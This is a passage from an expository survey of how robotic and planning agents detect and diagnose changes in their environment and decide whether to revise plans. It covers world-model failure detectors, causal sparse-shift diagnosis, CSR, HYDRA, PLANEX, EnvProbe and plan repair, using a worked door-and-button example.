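Researchers have begun to monitor physical robots in the same way, usually building on a large pretrained video model. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They trained a small world model only on successful runs, using NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer to compress the video. The model outputs an uncertainty with each prediction, so they could compare this uncertainty with the actual prediction error as alarm scores.

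They set the thresholds by conformal prediction. This method takes the highest score from each held-out successful run and places the threshold so that, say, 85 per cent of these scores fall below it. At most 15 per cent of future successful runs should then cause a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. Ward and colleagues note that wear, sensor drift and new surroundings break this condition, and these are among the changes a detector has to handle.

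Uncertainty classified 92.0 per cent of runs correctly and prediction error 87.9 per cent. The ranking may not hold, because the test set had only 16 runs and each figure varied by about 6 percentage points depending on which runs set the threshold. Another reason to doubt it is that uncertainty takes no account of what the robot then observes, as *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that error against a single predicted outcome can penalise normal variation. The fake-goal mistake also recurred with the cable robot, whose uncertainty rose during abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in training.

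In a simulated version of the block-pushing task, the same uncertainty score rose when Ward and colleagues recoloured the block or reduced its friction. The friction result seems to conflict with Khan and Šiljak's, but the scores differ. Ward and colleagues use a variance that the model learns to predict, and they take its highest smoothed value over a whole run. During the run, a sliding block may have reached positions that were rare in training, so those positions could have raised the score, rather than the reduced friction itself.

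A second model can help identify the kind of problem. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, trained one model on successful gauge readings and another on known failures, such as a blocked view of the needle. A video that fits neither model, for instance because of glare, counts as an anomaly. The system distinguished successes, known failures and anomalies with over 90 per cent accuracy, and it ran live on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) instead estimates uncertainty for each patch of the predicted video. In tests on a real robot arm, this method could single out the region around an unfamiliar object.

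A designer who has examples of failure can train a detector on them instead of relying on surprise. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) feeds the predictions of an action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2 into a network trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.94 on simulated tabletop tasks. On household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps, it was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method. The detector learns from the labels to ignore harmless oddities, but the labels cover only the kinds of failure that occurred in the training runs.

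## Finding out what has changed

A rise in prediction error shows that some part of the world model no longer fits, but not which part. If the corridor door still appears closed after a button press, the button or the door's motor may have failed, or the camera software may no longer recognise an open door. Each fault needs a different response. Engineers call tracing a failure to its cause "diagnosis", and causal models have their clearest claimed advantage there.

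A causal model expresses the probability of the whole system as a product of factors P(xᵢ | paᵢ), one for each mechanism. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) proposes that small changes usually alter only a few of these factors, which it calls the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. One of its examples compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but temperature depends on altitude in nearly the same way in both. A model with altitude as the cause therefore needs only its altitude factor changed when it is applied to the other country.

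### The door under two factorisations

For a press and a door, the joint probability factors in causal order as P(press) · P(door | press), and in the reverse, non-causal order as P(door) · P(press | door). Both describe the data equally well as long as nothing changes.

Suppose the robot presses the button on half of its passes. A press opens the door 95 per cent of the time, and on passes without a press the door is open 10 per cent of the time because people also use it. The table compares this case with two changes: the button wears out, or the robot starts pressing it on 80 per cent of its passes.

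| | Before | Worn button | More presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal order* | | | |
| P(press) | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| P(open \| press) | 0.95 | **0.50** | 0.95 |
| P(open \| no press) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Reverse order* | | | |
| P(open) | 0.53 | **0.30** | **0.78** |
| P(press \| open) | 0.90 | **0.83** | **0.97** |
| P(press \| closed) | 0.05 | **0.36** | **0.18** |

When the button wears, only one number changes in the model that follows the causal order, and that number describes the button. In the reverse model, all three numbers change, and their changes don't show that the button is the source. All three also change when the robot presses the button more often, although the button works as before.

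Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that for any two variables, a change in either causal factor changes both non-causal factors, barring exact numerical coincidences.

The same contrast can show which way an arrow points. For each candidate graph, Perry and colleagues count the factors that differ between each pair of environments, and they choose the graph with the lowest total. The table's three columns form three pairs, which give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 changed factors for the causal order and 6 for the reverse order. Both rows for P(door | press) belong to one factor. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, the arrows this method found mostly matched the established network.

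An agent that knows the graph can run a separate CUSUM test on each factor and suspect the one whose test raises the alarm. This requires higher thresholds, because a hundred tests that each raise a false alarm every 500 steps would together raise one about every five. Each threshold has to rise by log 100 = 4.6 to restore the overall rate. That lengthens the detection delay for the worn button from about 7.5 presses to 13.

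The agent can then repair only the part of its model that is wrong. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) notes that a causal model needs only partial adaptation after such a shift, whereas a non-causal model needs fine-tuning as a whole. For linear systems, *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) presents a method that looks directly for the hidden variables whose mechanisms have shifted, without recovering the graph that links them.

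### When changes are not sparse

Perry and colleagues stress that sparse shifts are only a hypothesis, and one that is hard to verify. A power cut, for example, disables the button, the door motor and the lights together. If the model includes mains power as a variable, only the mechanism that sets the power has changed, but otherwise several mechanisms have changed at once. Perry and colleagues describe a spectrum from the laws of physics, where no mechanism shifts, to simplified models that omit so many causes that every mechanism shifts.

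The choice of records to compare also matters. Suppose a technician replaced the button in March, the door spring in June and the camera in September. Consecutive months differ in at most one mechanism, but pooling the whole year's records shows changes in all three. In simulations with six variables, Perry and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons recovered the whole graph given enough environments. A standard method that pooled the data revealed no more about the arrows than data from a single stable environment would have.

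For learning the graph, very rare changes are as unhelpful as very common ones. Let ρ be the probability that a given mechanism differs between two environments, and assume it is the same for every mechanism. With n environments, the chance that the count fails to separate a variable's true causes from a given wrong set is at most

(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋.

For 20 environments, this is 6 per cent if ρ is 0.5, but 61 per cent if ρ is 0.05 or 0.95.

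An agent may still be able to work out what has changed when many things change at once, if only a few of the changes are large enough to detect. Badly chosen variables are a more basic problem, because even a single fault then shows up in several of them. This happens with the rotated mixtures of door angle and light level.

### CSR: adjusting a number or adding a variable

The model may be unable to represent a change, even to a single mechanism. If the door opens more slowly, the model only needs a new value for its speed, but if somebody installs a badge reader, the model needs a new variable for whether the robot carries a badge. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* also distinguishes updating parameters within a fixed causal structure from revising the structure, but its contribution is conceptual.

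Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, present a method, CSR, that makes this choice automatically. It adds two things to a Dreamer-type world model. On/off masks record which variables influence which, and a change factor θ, a short list of numbers, captures what is peculiar to the current task. Each state variable then follows

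P(s′ₖ | paₖ, θ),

and θ can also enter the predictions of observations and rewards. In the corridor, one entry of θ might represent the brightness of the lights and another the stiffness of the door. When a new task begins, CSR proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the rest of the model and re-estimate only θ from the new data.
2. Measure the error in predicting the next observation. If it is below the model's final error on the first task, the existing variables are sufficient, so go to step 4.
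3. Otherwise, add state variables and concentrate training on the new parts. A search chooses how many to add, based on how much each choice reduces the prediction error.
4. Prune the graph. A penalty on arrows removes those that contribute little. CSR then ignores any variable that affects neither the observation, nor the reward, nor another variable, but keeps it in case a later task needs it.

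Because the policy takes θ as an input, the agent can keep its old policy and supply the new θ if step 2 succeeds. If CSR has added variables, the agent has to extend the policy network and train it further.

Yang and colleagues tested CSR on their own simulated tasks, as well as on CartPole, CoinRun (a platform game) and five Atari games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each task built on the last. The table shows average scores out of 500. AdaRL is an earlier method that adapts to each task but can't add variables.

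| | Original task | New cart mass and gravity | Friction on the track | Extra force settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| AdaRL | 500 | 468 | 410 | 408 |
| Dreamer | 500 | 398 | 312 | 356 |
| Steps of data CSR needed | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The gap between CSR and AdaRL was widest when the task introduced friction or new actions, which is consistent with adding variables being helpful. CSR also did best in CoinRun when moving from easy levels to hard ones with unfamiliar enemies. It had the highest average score in all five Atari games, although its margin in Pong (19.6 against 18.0 for Dreamer) was smaller than the variation between runs. Without the masks, CSR learned more slowly in Atari and scored lower, which suggests that the causal structure itself helps.

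Most of this evidence concerns reward, so it shows that the agent adapted but not that it identified the right cause. A flexible θ might absorb the effects of a missing variable well enough to pass step 2, and an unusually noisy task might fail it even when no variable is missing. Yang and colleagues prove that θ can be recovered when transitions are linear. For nonlinear transitions they have only experiments, in which the learned values rose or fell steadily with the true ones. The friction test was also fairly easy to diagnose, because coloured segments of track showed where the friction differed. The main limitation they name is that CSR handles differences between tasks but not changes over time. It starts from a known boundary between tasks, and a working robot would need a detector to supply that boundary.

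### The Meta-Causal Graph: rules that switch

In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) treat some apparent changes in an environment's rules as switches within one unchanging system. In their example, pushing opens an unlocked door but has no effect on a locked one. If a caretaker locked the door every evening and unlocked it every morning, an agent that treated each switch as a new rule would have to relearn how the door works twice a day.

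A Meta-Causal Graph contains a separate causal subgraph for each hidden condition, or "meta state", and a mapping that selects the subgraph for the current situation. If a door opens when pushed in one condition but not in another, only one of the two subgraphs has an arrow from push to open. An agent that has learned both subgraphs needs only to recognise which condition holds.

A neural network converts the current state into a list of numbers and matches it to the nearest of several learned prototypes. Each prototype has a table of probabilities, one for every possible arrow. The agent earns a curiosity reward equal to the total entropy of these probabilities, so it seeks out situations where the arrows are uncertain. An arrow with probability 0.5 adds one bit to the reward, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.08 bits.

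The agent then sets a variable to a chosen value and compares its predictions for the other variables with and without that intervention. It uses the result to raise or lower the probability of each arrow. Zhao and colleagues prove that a set of interventions uniquely determines a subgraph if, for every arrow, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow joins. The designer does not need to know the number of meta states in advance, because extra prototypes do little harm, but having too few markedly reduced accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

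The mapping depends on the observed state, which limits what the method can diagnose. It can learn about a lock if a variable such as the bolt's position reveals the lock. If an electrician rewires the button and leaves no trace in the state, the mapping would have to select two different subgraphs for the same observed state.

Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in Chemical, a synthetic environment whose causal graph depends on the state of its objects, and in Magnetic, a simulated robot-arm task. They corrupted some of the variables to test the agent's predictions. With two corrupted variables in one version of Chemical, accuracy over eight runs averaged 63 per cent (standard deviation 14 points), compared with 58 per cent (10 points) for FCDL, the closest competitor, which also learns several subgraphs but does not explore actively. In the other version, the averages were 52 and 51 per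 cent. On the robot arm, the average reward was 3.19, compared with 2.77 for FCDL and 2.85 for the best alternative.

The evidence that several subgraphs are better than one is stronger than the evidence for active exploration. CDL, which learns a single fixed graph, reached only 35 to 42 per cent in Chemical. Zhao and colleagues tested two reduced versions of their own agent, without some of its intervention and exploration components. Each was less accurate than the full agent in most of the six settings but slightly more accurate in one.

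### HYDRA: searching for a small repair

CSR and the Meta-Causal Graph learn their structure from data. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, which starts from a planning model written by people. The model lists actions, events such as collisions, and continuous processes such as a ball's flight under gravity. Separate parts of the environment have separate entries, so a repair can target just one.

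After carrying out a plan, HYDRA simulates the same actions in its model and compares the result with what happened. The general form of its inconsistency score is

C = (1/T) Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖observed stateᵢ − simulated stateᵢ‖,

where T is the length of the run. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight because small errors accumulate. If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair. Each basic edit adds a fixed amount to one number in the model or subtracts it. For every candidate repair, HYDRA simulates the plan again and recomputes the score. It gives priority to repairs with low scores and few edits, and stops when the score falls below the threshold.

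Suppose the corridor model predicts that the door swings 30 degrees per second, but the robot observes angles of 20, 40 and 60 degrees after one, two and three seconds. With γ = 0.9, the score is 15.7. If each edit changes the speed by 5 degrees per second, one reduction halves the score and a second brings it to zero. Edits to the robot's wheel speed leave the door's predicted angles unchanged, so they don't lower the score and there is no reason to keep them. An engineer can also easily inspect the repair, which changes the door's speed from 30 to 20 degrees per second.

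Mohan and colleagues built agents for three environments, with scores and thresholds adapted to each:

| Environment | Task | What the score compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Balance a pole for 200 steps on a cart that moves in four directions | Positions and velocities | 0.009 |
| Science Birds | Destroy pigs with birds from a slingshot, as in Angry Birds | Which pigs survive, and the bird's greatest height | 10 |
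| PogoStick | Gather materials and craft a pogo stick in Minecraft | Mainly the number of objects | 2 |

The thresholds reflect how accurate each model is. In Science Birds, a single pig that unexpectedly survives adds 50 points to the score, well above the threshold. The agent therefore repairs the model only after the score has been above it in more than three consecutive episodes. The agent also checks for unfamiliar objects and for rewards that differ from a neural network's forecast. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts after few interactions, but only to certain types of change.

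The number of possible repairs grows quickly with the number of editable quantities. HYDRA therefore has a focused version that tries only repeated edits of one kind, because it assumes that every change has a single root cause. For example, a slight rotation of a mobile robot makes both of its coordinates wrong. Mohan and colleagues borrow this assumption from fault diagnosis, where it is based on parts failing independently. If each of ten parts fails with probability 0.01, exactly one failure is about 22 times as likely as exactly two. The single-cause assumption is a stricter form of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and it is wrong when one fault causes another, such as when a jammed door burns out its motor.

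The designer must also decide in advance which numbers HYDRA may edit and by how much. These edits could correct the door's speed but not add a badge reader to the model. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) share the broader aim of working out the nature of many kinds of change from limited observations.

An agent can sometimes recover by trial and error, without diagnosing what changed. In one altered Science Birds level, hitting the lower pig brings down a platform, and the debris shields the upper pig. HYDRA moves the first task on its list to the end, so it shoots the upper pig first and wins.

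### Tests that separate explanations

All of these methods can leave several explanations that fit the data equally well. Suppose the door has stayed closed after each of the robot's last five presses. Either the button no longer sends a current, or the motor no longer responds to one. These faults are in different arrows of the graph press → current → door, but either would make the next press fail too, so more presses cannot show which fault occurred.

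The robot needs an action whose result depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose it can send a radio command that supplies the current without using the button, which is the intervention do(current = on). The door should then open with probability 0.95 if the button is at fault and perhaps 0.02 if the motor is. Buttons fail more often than motors in this building, so the robot begins with probabilities of 0.7 for the button and 0.3 for the motor.

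If the door opens, Bayes' rule gives

P(button at fault | door opens) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 0.99.

If it stays closed, the probability that the motor is at fault rises from 0.3 to 0.89. A single command therefore nearly settles the question, whatever the outcome. On average, the test removes 0.67 of the robot's initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty, while another press would remove none.

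A useful test for one pair of explanations may not help with another. If the camera software now mistakes open doors for closed ones, the door will appear closed after the radio command as well, just as it would with a broken motor. To check this, the robot could press the button and then reach into the doorway:

| Fault | Press again | Send the radio command | Press and reach into the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
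| Button | Looks closed | Looks open | Arm meets the door |
| Motor | Looks closed | Looks closed | Arm meets the door |
| Camera software | Looks closed | Looks closed | Arm passes through |

*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) builds such tests into a planning agent. When the agent observes a transition that its model cannot explain, it adds several candidate models and explores to decide between them. Then it updates its model and computes a new policy. HYDRA runs a simpler kind of experiment when it encounters an unknown object. In Science Birds it shoots a bird at the object, and in PogoStick it picks the object up.

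The curiosity reward of Zhao and colleagues is only a rough guide to choosing such tests. It measures how uncertain the arrows are in the current state, not how much a particular intervention would reduce that uncertainty. So at the closed door, another press and the radio command would get the same reward.

A test can also mislead if it does more than the robot assumes. If the radio command restarts the whole control box, it may unfreeze the motor controller. The door would then open, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the button had been at fault. Other tests are impossible because the agent can't reach the necessary state, a problem that Zhao and colleagues leave unsolved.

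The diagnosis also needs only enough detail for the agent to choose what to do next. If the radio command can replace the button, the robot should find out whether the motor still responds, provided the test is worth running. If the robot would take the same detour for either fault, it can leave a technician to find out which fault occurred.

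## Deciding whether to revise the current plan

Suppose the robot has established that the button in its corridor now fails half the time. It still has to decide whether to press the button or take another route. A change may not affect the current task, or it may slow the plan down but still leave it better than every alternative. Revising the plan also takes computing time, and the agent may have to abandon half-finished work.

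### Can the plan still succeed?

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, a program that supervised the plans of a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Another program, STRIPS, produced the plans from each action's preconditions and effects. PLANEX stored each plan in a triangle table, in which a step's row contains the facts the step needs and the columns show where each fact came from, either an earlier step or the starting state. Later planners keep similar records, called causal links. In the corridor, for example, pressing the button supplies the fact "door open", which the robot needs to drive through, so this fact matters only between those two steps.

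The triangle table also gives the facts that must hold now for the rest of the plan to work. For the delivery they might be:

| What remains of the plan | Facts that must hold now |
|---|---|
| Drive to the door, press, drive through, hand over | Corridor clear, button works, robot has the parcel |
| Press, drive through, hand over | Robot at the door, button works, robot has the parcel |
| Drive through, hand over | Robot at the door, door open, robot has the parcel |
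| Hand over | Robot in the office, robot has the parcel |
| Nothing | Parcel delivered |

After every action, PLANEX checks the rows from the bottom up and continues from the first one whose facts all hold. If a colleague is holding the door open when the robot arrives, the robot skips pressing the button. If pressing the button fails, the robot is still at the door, so it presses again. If the parcel has fallen off, no row holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. The table doesn't include the lighting or buttons elsewhere in the building, so changes to them never interrupt the delivery.

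PLANEX can also adapt a plan without calling the planner, because its stored plans contain placeholders instead of particular rooms and doors. In an example from the paper, a robot heading for a third room finds the door from the second room locked. PLANEX may then be able to repeat the same general steps to go through a fourth room instead.

This check is only as reliable as the robot's model. If the model still lists a broken button as working, the second row holds after every failed press and the robot keeps pressing forever, so the robot has to correct its model before it can judge the plan.

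### Is it still the best plan?

A plan can remain valid after a better one has become available. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) gives the example of an agent that drives to one of two markets to buy goods. Suppose a round trip to the first market costs 4 and each item there costs 3, while a round trip to the second costs 10 and each item costs 2. For five items, the first market is cheaper, at 19 against 20. If the order grows to eight items, the second is cheaper, at 26 against 28. The original plan would still deliver the goods, so checking its preconditions would not reveal that it is no longer the cheaper option.

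Fritz and McIlraith's method reuses information that a planner normally throws away. The planner, A*, builds many partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost. This estimate is the cost so far plus a guess, never too high, at the remaining cost. When A* finds the best complete plan, it also has a list of unfinished alternatives, each with a lower limit on its cost.

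The method stores these limits and the plan's cost as formulas over the current facts. It also keeps the alternatives that were impossible at planning time, in case they become possible. When the agent observes an unexpected fact, the method recomputes only the formulas that contain it. The plan is still optimal if it remains valid and no feasible alternative now has a lower limit than the plan's cost. Otherwise the agent replans. Replanning is sometimes unnecessary, because an alternative with a low limit may turn out to be expensive or impossible once the planner completes it.

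Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on nine shopping problems by changing individual facts, for instance by raising or lowering a number by up to half. Of the 2,574 changes, 105 made the plan invalid. In 1,785 cases the method confirmed the plan was still optimal. The other 684 led to replanning, and in 340 of those the planner found that the old plan was still the best. Only 449 changes, or 17 per cent, therefore required a different plan. The check was on average about 200 times faster than replanning, and slower in only eight cases.

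The 17 per cent figure depends on which facts the tests changed and by how much, so it is a poor guide to how often plans need revising elsewhere. The method also assumes that, after the change, the actions still work as described and the cost estimates are still never too high. It would not detect a new shortcut that the model doesn't contain. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Policy Execution*, address the same problem for policies in environments where outcomes are partly random.

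### When a better plan is worth the switch

Even when a better plan exists, the improvement may be too small to justify the change. The agent should revise when

expected cost of finishing the current plan − expected cost of finishing the new one > cost of replanning + cost of switching.

Suppose the robot is standing at the door. Each press takes 2 steps, including the wait to see whether the door opens, and the detour takes 6. If each press works with probability p, independently of the others, the robot needs 1/p presses on average, which take 2/p steps. The door route is better as long as

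2/p < 6, or p > 1/3.

A fall in the success rate from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the expected number of steps from 2.1 to 4. The robot should keep its plan even though this change is large and CUSUM detects it in about eight presses.

If planning the detour takes 1 step, the robot should switch only when 2/p exceeds 7, which moves the threshold to p = 2/7, or about 0.29. With a success rate of 0.3, the door route takes 6.7 steps on average, so the robot should still use it, although the detour would be shorter if it were already planned. For ten deliveries, the robot plans the detour only once, so the threshold rises to 20/61, or about 0.33.

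In this example the robot knows the length of the detour in advance, but an agent usually cannot know how good a new plan will be until it has computed it. The lower bounds left over from A* search help because no alternative can cost less than the lowest of them. If the current plan costs 28 and the lowest bound is 26, replanning can save at most 2, so the agent can skip it if replanning itself would cost 3.

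### Pressing a button that may be dead

So far the robot has known the success rate. Now suppose that it knows only that the button either works half the time or is completely dead, and that the chance that it works at all is b = 0.95 at the start. A dead button always fails, so every failure makes this explanation more likely. By Bayes' rule, a failed press changes b to

0.5b / (0.5b + (1 − b)) = b / (2 − b).

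A press takes 2 steps and opens the door with probability b/2. An open door saves the 6-step detour, so a press is worth making if 6 × b/2 > 2, or b > 2/3.

| Failures so far | Chance that the button works, b | Chance that the next press opens the door | Expected saving from one more press, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
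| 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.37 |

The robot should press up to four times, then take the detour if they all fail. It only has to look one press ahead. Each failure lowers b, so a press that isn't worth making now won't become worthwhile after more failures.

This policy takes 4.62 steps on average, compared with 6 for taking the detour at once and 5.15 for giving up after one failure. Stopping one press too early or too late adds very few steps, since the average is 4.64 when giving up after three failures and 4.66 after five. A rough estimate of b would therefore work almost as well here.

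How many times the robot should press the button depends heavily on the length of the detour. If the detour took 20 steps, the robot should give up only after seven failures. If it took 3, the robot should never press, because even a working button takes 4 steps on average. A change detector alone cannot make these distinctions, because its threshold doesn't depend on the detour's length.

Future trips also make it worthwhile to keep pressing. If ten more deliveries will follow, one successful press would prove that the button works and shorten each of them from 6 steps to 4. The possible saving rises from 6 steps to 26, so the robot should keep pressing while b is above 0.15, which again means seven failures.

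### When a check is worth its cost

Instead of learning about the button by pressing it, the robot might be able to ask. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, works out when an agent should pay to check a fact that its plan relies on. In the paper's example, an agent travels from A through B to C, and the road from B to C may become blocked. The expected value of checking the road at B is

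Pr(road blocked) × (value of the best alternative from B − value of discovering the blockage on the road).

The agent should check for changes when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking. Checking early leaves more alternatives open. For example, a driver who hears of a traffic jam before setting out can avoid it entirely. But a jam several hours' drive away may clear before the driver gets there, and a new one may form after the check.

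Suppose the robot can spend 1 step querying the building's maintenance system to learn for certain whether the button is dead. Before the first press, this information would save 0.52 steps on average, so the query isn't worth making. After two failed presses it would save an average of 1.11 steps, and after three, 1.30, so the query is worth making in both cases.

After two failures, the robot does slightly better to press a third time and send the query only if that press fails too. This takes another 5.28 steps on average, compared with 5.35 for sending the query immediately, even though two failures is the first point at which the query would save more steps than it takes. Boutilier makes the same point about the road, where whether to check at A depends on whether the agent will be able to check at B.

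An exact solution has to consider every sequence of checks and actions, as well as the chance that a report is wrong. When Boutilier wrote, even plans with only three steps and three uncertain facts were hard for the best algorithms. Boutilier therefore solves the problem for each fact separately and combines the results. This method works for plans with hundreds of steps, and in a small set of test problems its solutions were generally close to the best possible. It assumes that facts fail independently, but a power cut can make several facts false at once.

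### EnvProbe: choosing what to check

Boutilier's calculation needs failure probabilities and the values of alternative plans, which an agent built on a language model rarely has. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, replace it with a simple score. Their system, EnvProbe, keeps a list of beliefs about the environment and gives each one four scores between 0 and 1:

- importance, meaning how much the task depends on the belief;
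- dependency, meaning how directly the next action relies on it;
- staleness, which is the number of steps since the last check divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1;
- uncertainty, which is 1 minus the confidence that the language model reports.

EnvProbe adds the four scores. If the highest total reaches a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, the agent uses a step to look up the true value, corrects the belief and replans. Otherwise it carries out its next action.

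In the corridor, the belief that the button works might score 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5, and a belief about the lights 0.1 + 0 + 1 + 0.6 = 1.7. The robot would check the button even though it is confident that the button works. This makes sense because a language model can be confident and wrong. If an agent has ten false beliefs and is confident of seven, it can find at most three of them by checking only the beliefs it is uncertain about.

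Adding the scores can lead an agent to recheck a fact it is already certain of. Boutilier's formula avoids this by multiplying the chance of a failure by the loss it would cause, so a fact that is certain is never worth checking. With EnvProbe, the button would still score 2 immediately after a check that removed all doubt, and the agent might check it again if the threshold were below 2.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, in three simulated environments. One involves tools that depend on one another, and the other two involve locations, locks and routes that change. They measured the share of beliefs that were correct at the end:

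| Method | Tool environment | Spatial environments |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at regular intervals | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| EnvProbe | 43.1% | 34.1% |
| EnvProbe without importance | 27.1% | – |
| EnvProbe without dependency | 31.0% | – |
| EnvProbe without staleness | 40.5% | – |
| EnvProbe without uncertainty | 48.8% | – |

Importance and dependency account for most of the benefit. Removing the model's reported uncertainty made its beliefs more accurate, but the agent completed only 8.2 per cent of its tasks instead of 20.5 per cent. Song and Cai attribute the drop to the steps that checking uses up. Suppose a task needs 12 effective actions, the agent has 20 steps, and 60 per cent of its actions are effective. Their upper limit on the chance of success is 20 × 0.6 / 12 = 1. Five checks lower the limit to 0.75, unless they make the remaining actions more effective.

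The evidence that checking helps at all is weaker than the comparison with regular checks suggests. In the spatial environments, the paper reports 38.7 per cent accuracy for an agent that never checks, higher than EnvProbe's 34.1 per cent. These figures may not be comparable, because the same table lists two different results for another method on the spatial tasks. In the tool environment, by the paper's own count, none of EnvProbe's checks corrected a false belief. Song and Cai attribute this to beliefs with no value filled in and to limitations of the scorer, but the source of the improvement in that environment remains unclear.

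### How often to reconsider

An agent can also spend less time deliberating by reconsidering its plan only occasionally. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studies this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before considering another, while a "cautious" agent reconsiders after every step.

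The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. But the cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they stopped pursuing holes that had disappeared and took advantage of new ones.

A simple calculation shows why the best policy shifts. Suppose a goal disappears with a small probability q at each step, the agent notices only when it reconsiders, and reconsidering costs r steps. If it reconsiders every m steps, it spends r/m per step on deliberation. It also wastes about m/2 steps each time a goal disappears, or qm/2 per step. The total is smallest when

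m = √(2r/q).

With r = 1, an agent whose goals disappear once every 200 steps should reconsider every 20 steps. If its trips take only 10 steps, it should behave like a bold agent and finish each trip before reconsidering. If goals disappear four times as often, the best interval halves to 10 steps.

Reconsidering at fixed intervals is still crude. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan, but it can't know when that is without reconsidering. Tests that need little computation, such as the one by Fritz and McIlraith, come closer to this ideal because they can rule out most changes as irrelevant to the plan before the agent starts a full search.

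### Learning to recognise a bad step

A model can also learn from examples when an agent should depart from its intended course. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to judge each step another language-model agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The judge labels a step "critical" if it makes necessary progress, "exploratory" if it reduces uncertainty, and "noisy" if it is repetitive, irrelevant or heading in the wrong direction. The system carries out critical and exploratory steps as proposed. It replaces a noisy step and the reasoning behind it, so that the faulty reasoning doesn't stay in the agent's history and influence later decisions.

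To create the training labels, a strong language model reads the complete record of a successful attempt and labels each step by what it contributed. The judge then learns to predict each label from only the information available before that step.

On 3,000 test decisions, the judge had a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives the three labels equal weight) of 70.5 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent for the best general-purpose model tested. Across six benchmarks in web search, command-line work and software engineering, the full system scored 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than the best alternative, such as choosing among three proposed actions. The smallest agent, with 4 billion parameters, gained the most, and the largest, with 35 billion, gained the least. The judge is built on the 35-billion-parameter model, so some of the smaller agents' gains may come from the help of a more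 capable model.

The separate exploratory label is useful because a step that only gathers information can look like a waste of time. However, the judge doesn't weigh a revision's expected benefits against its drawbacks. The benchmarks also don't test sudden changes in the environment. Sun and colleagues describe plans that become outdated mostly because an agent ignores evidence it has already seen, so it is unclear how well the judge would handle a button that stopped working halfway through a task.

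### Repairing a plan or starting afresh

Once an agent has decided to revise, it can adapt the old plan or discard it and plan again from the current state. Adapting the plan seems likely to be faster, because most of it may still be good. Fikes and colleagues observed that a few actions are typically enough to return their robot to its original plan.

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that repairing a plan is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch, even if the old and new goals differ in a single fact. Repair can even be harder if the agent insists on keeping as many of the old steps as possible. For some families of problems, a planner can find a new plan in polynomial time, which grows moderately with the size of the problem, but finding the plan that keeps the most old steps is NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time method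 is known. This is harder because the agent must also determine which of the old steps can be kept together in a working plan.

These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary disruptions may be much easier. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) experimentally compared replanning with a repair method based on the LPG planner. Repair produced plans closer to the original and could also be more efficient. This is consistent with the theory, because a repair method can start from the old plan without having to preserve as much of it as possible. Nebel and Koehler recommend strict preservation only when keeping the old steps is crucial.

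Repair methods are also hard to compare because they may be solving different problems. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines three algorithms for hierarchical planners, which break large tasks into smaller ones, and finds that each uses a different definition of plan repair.

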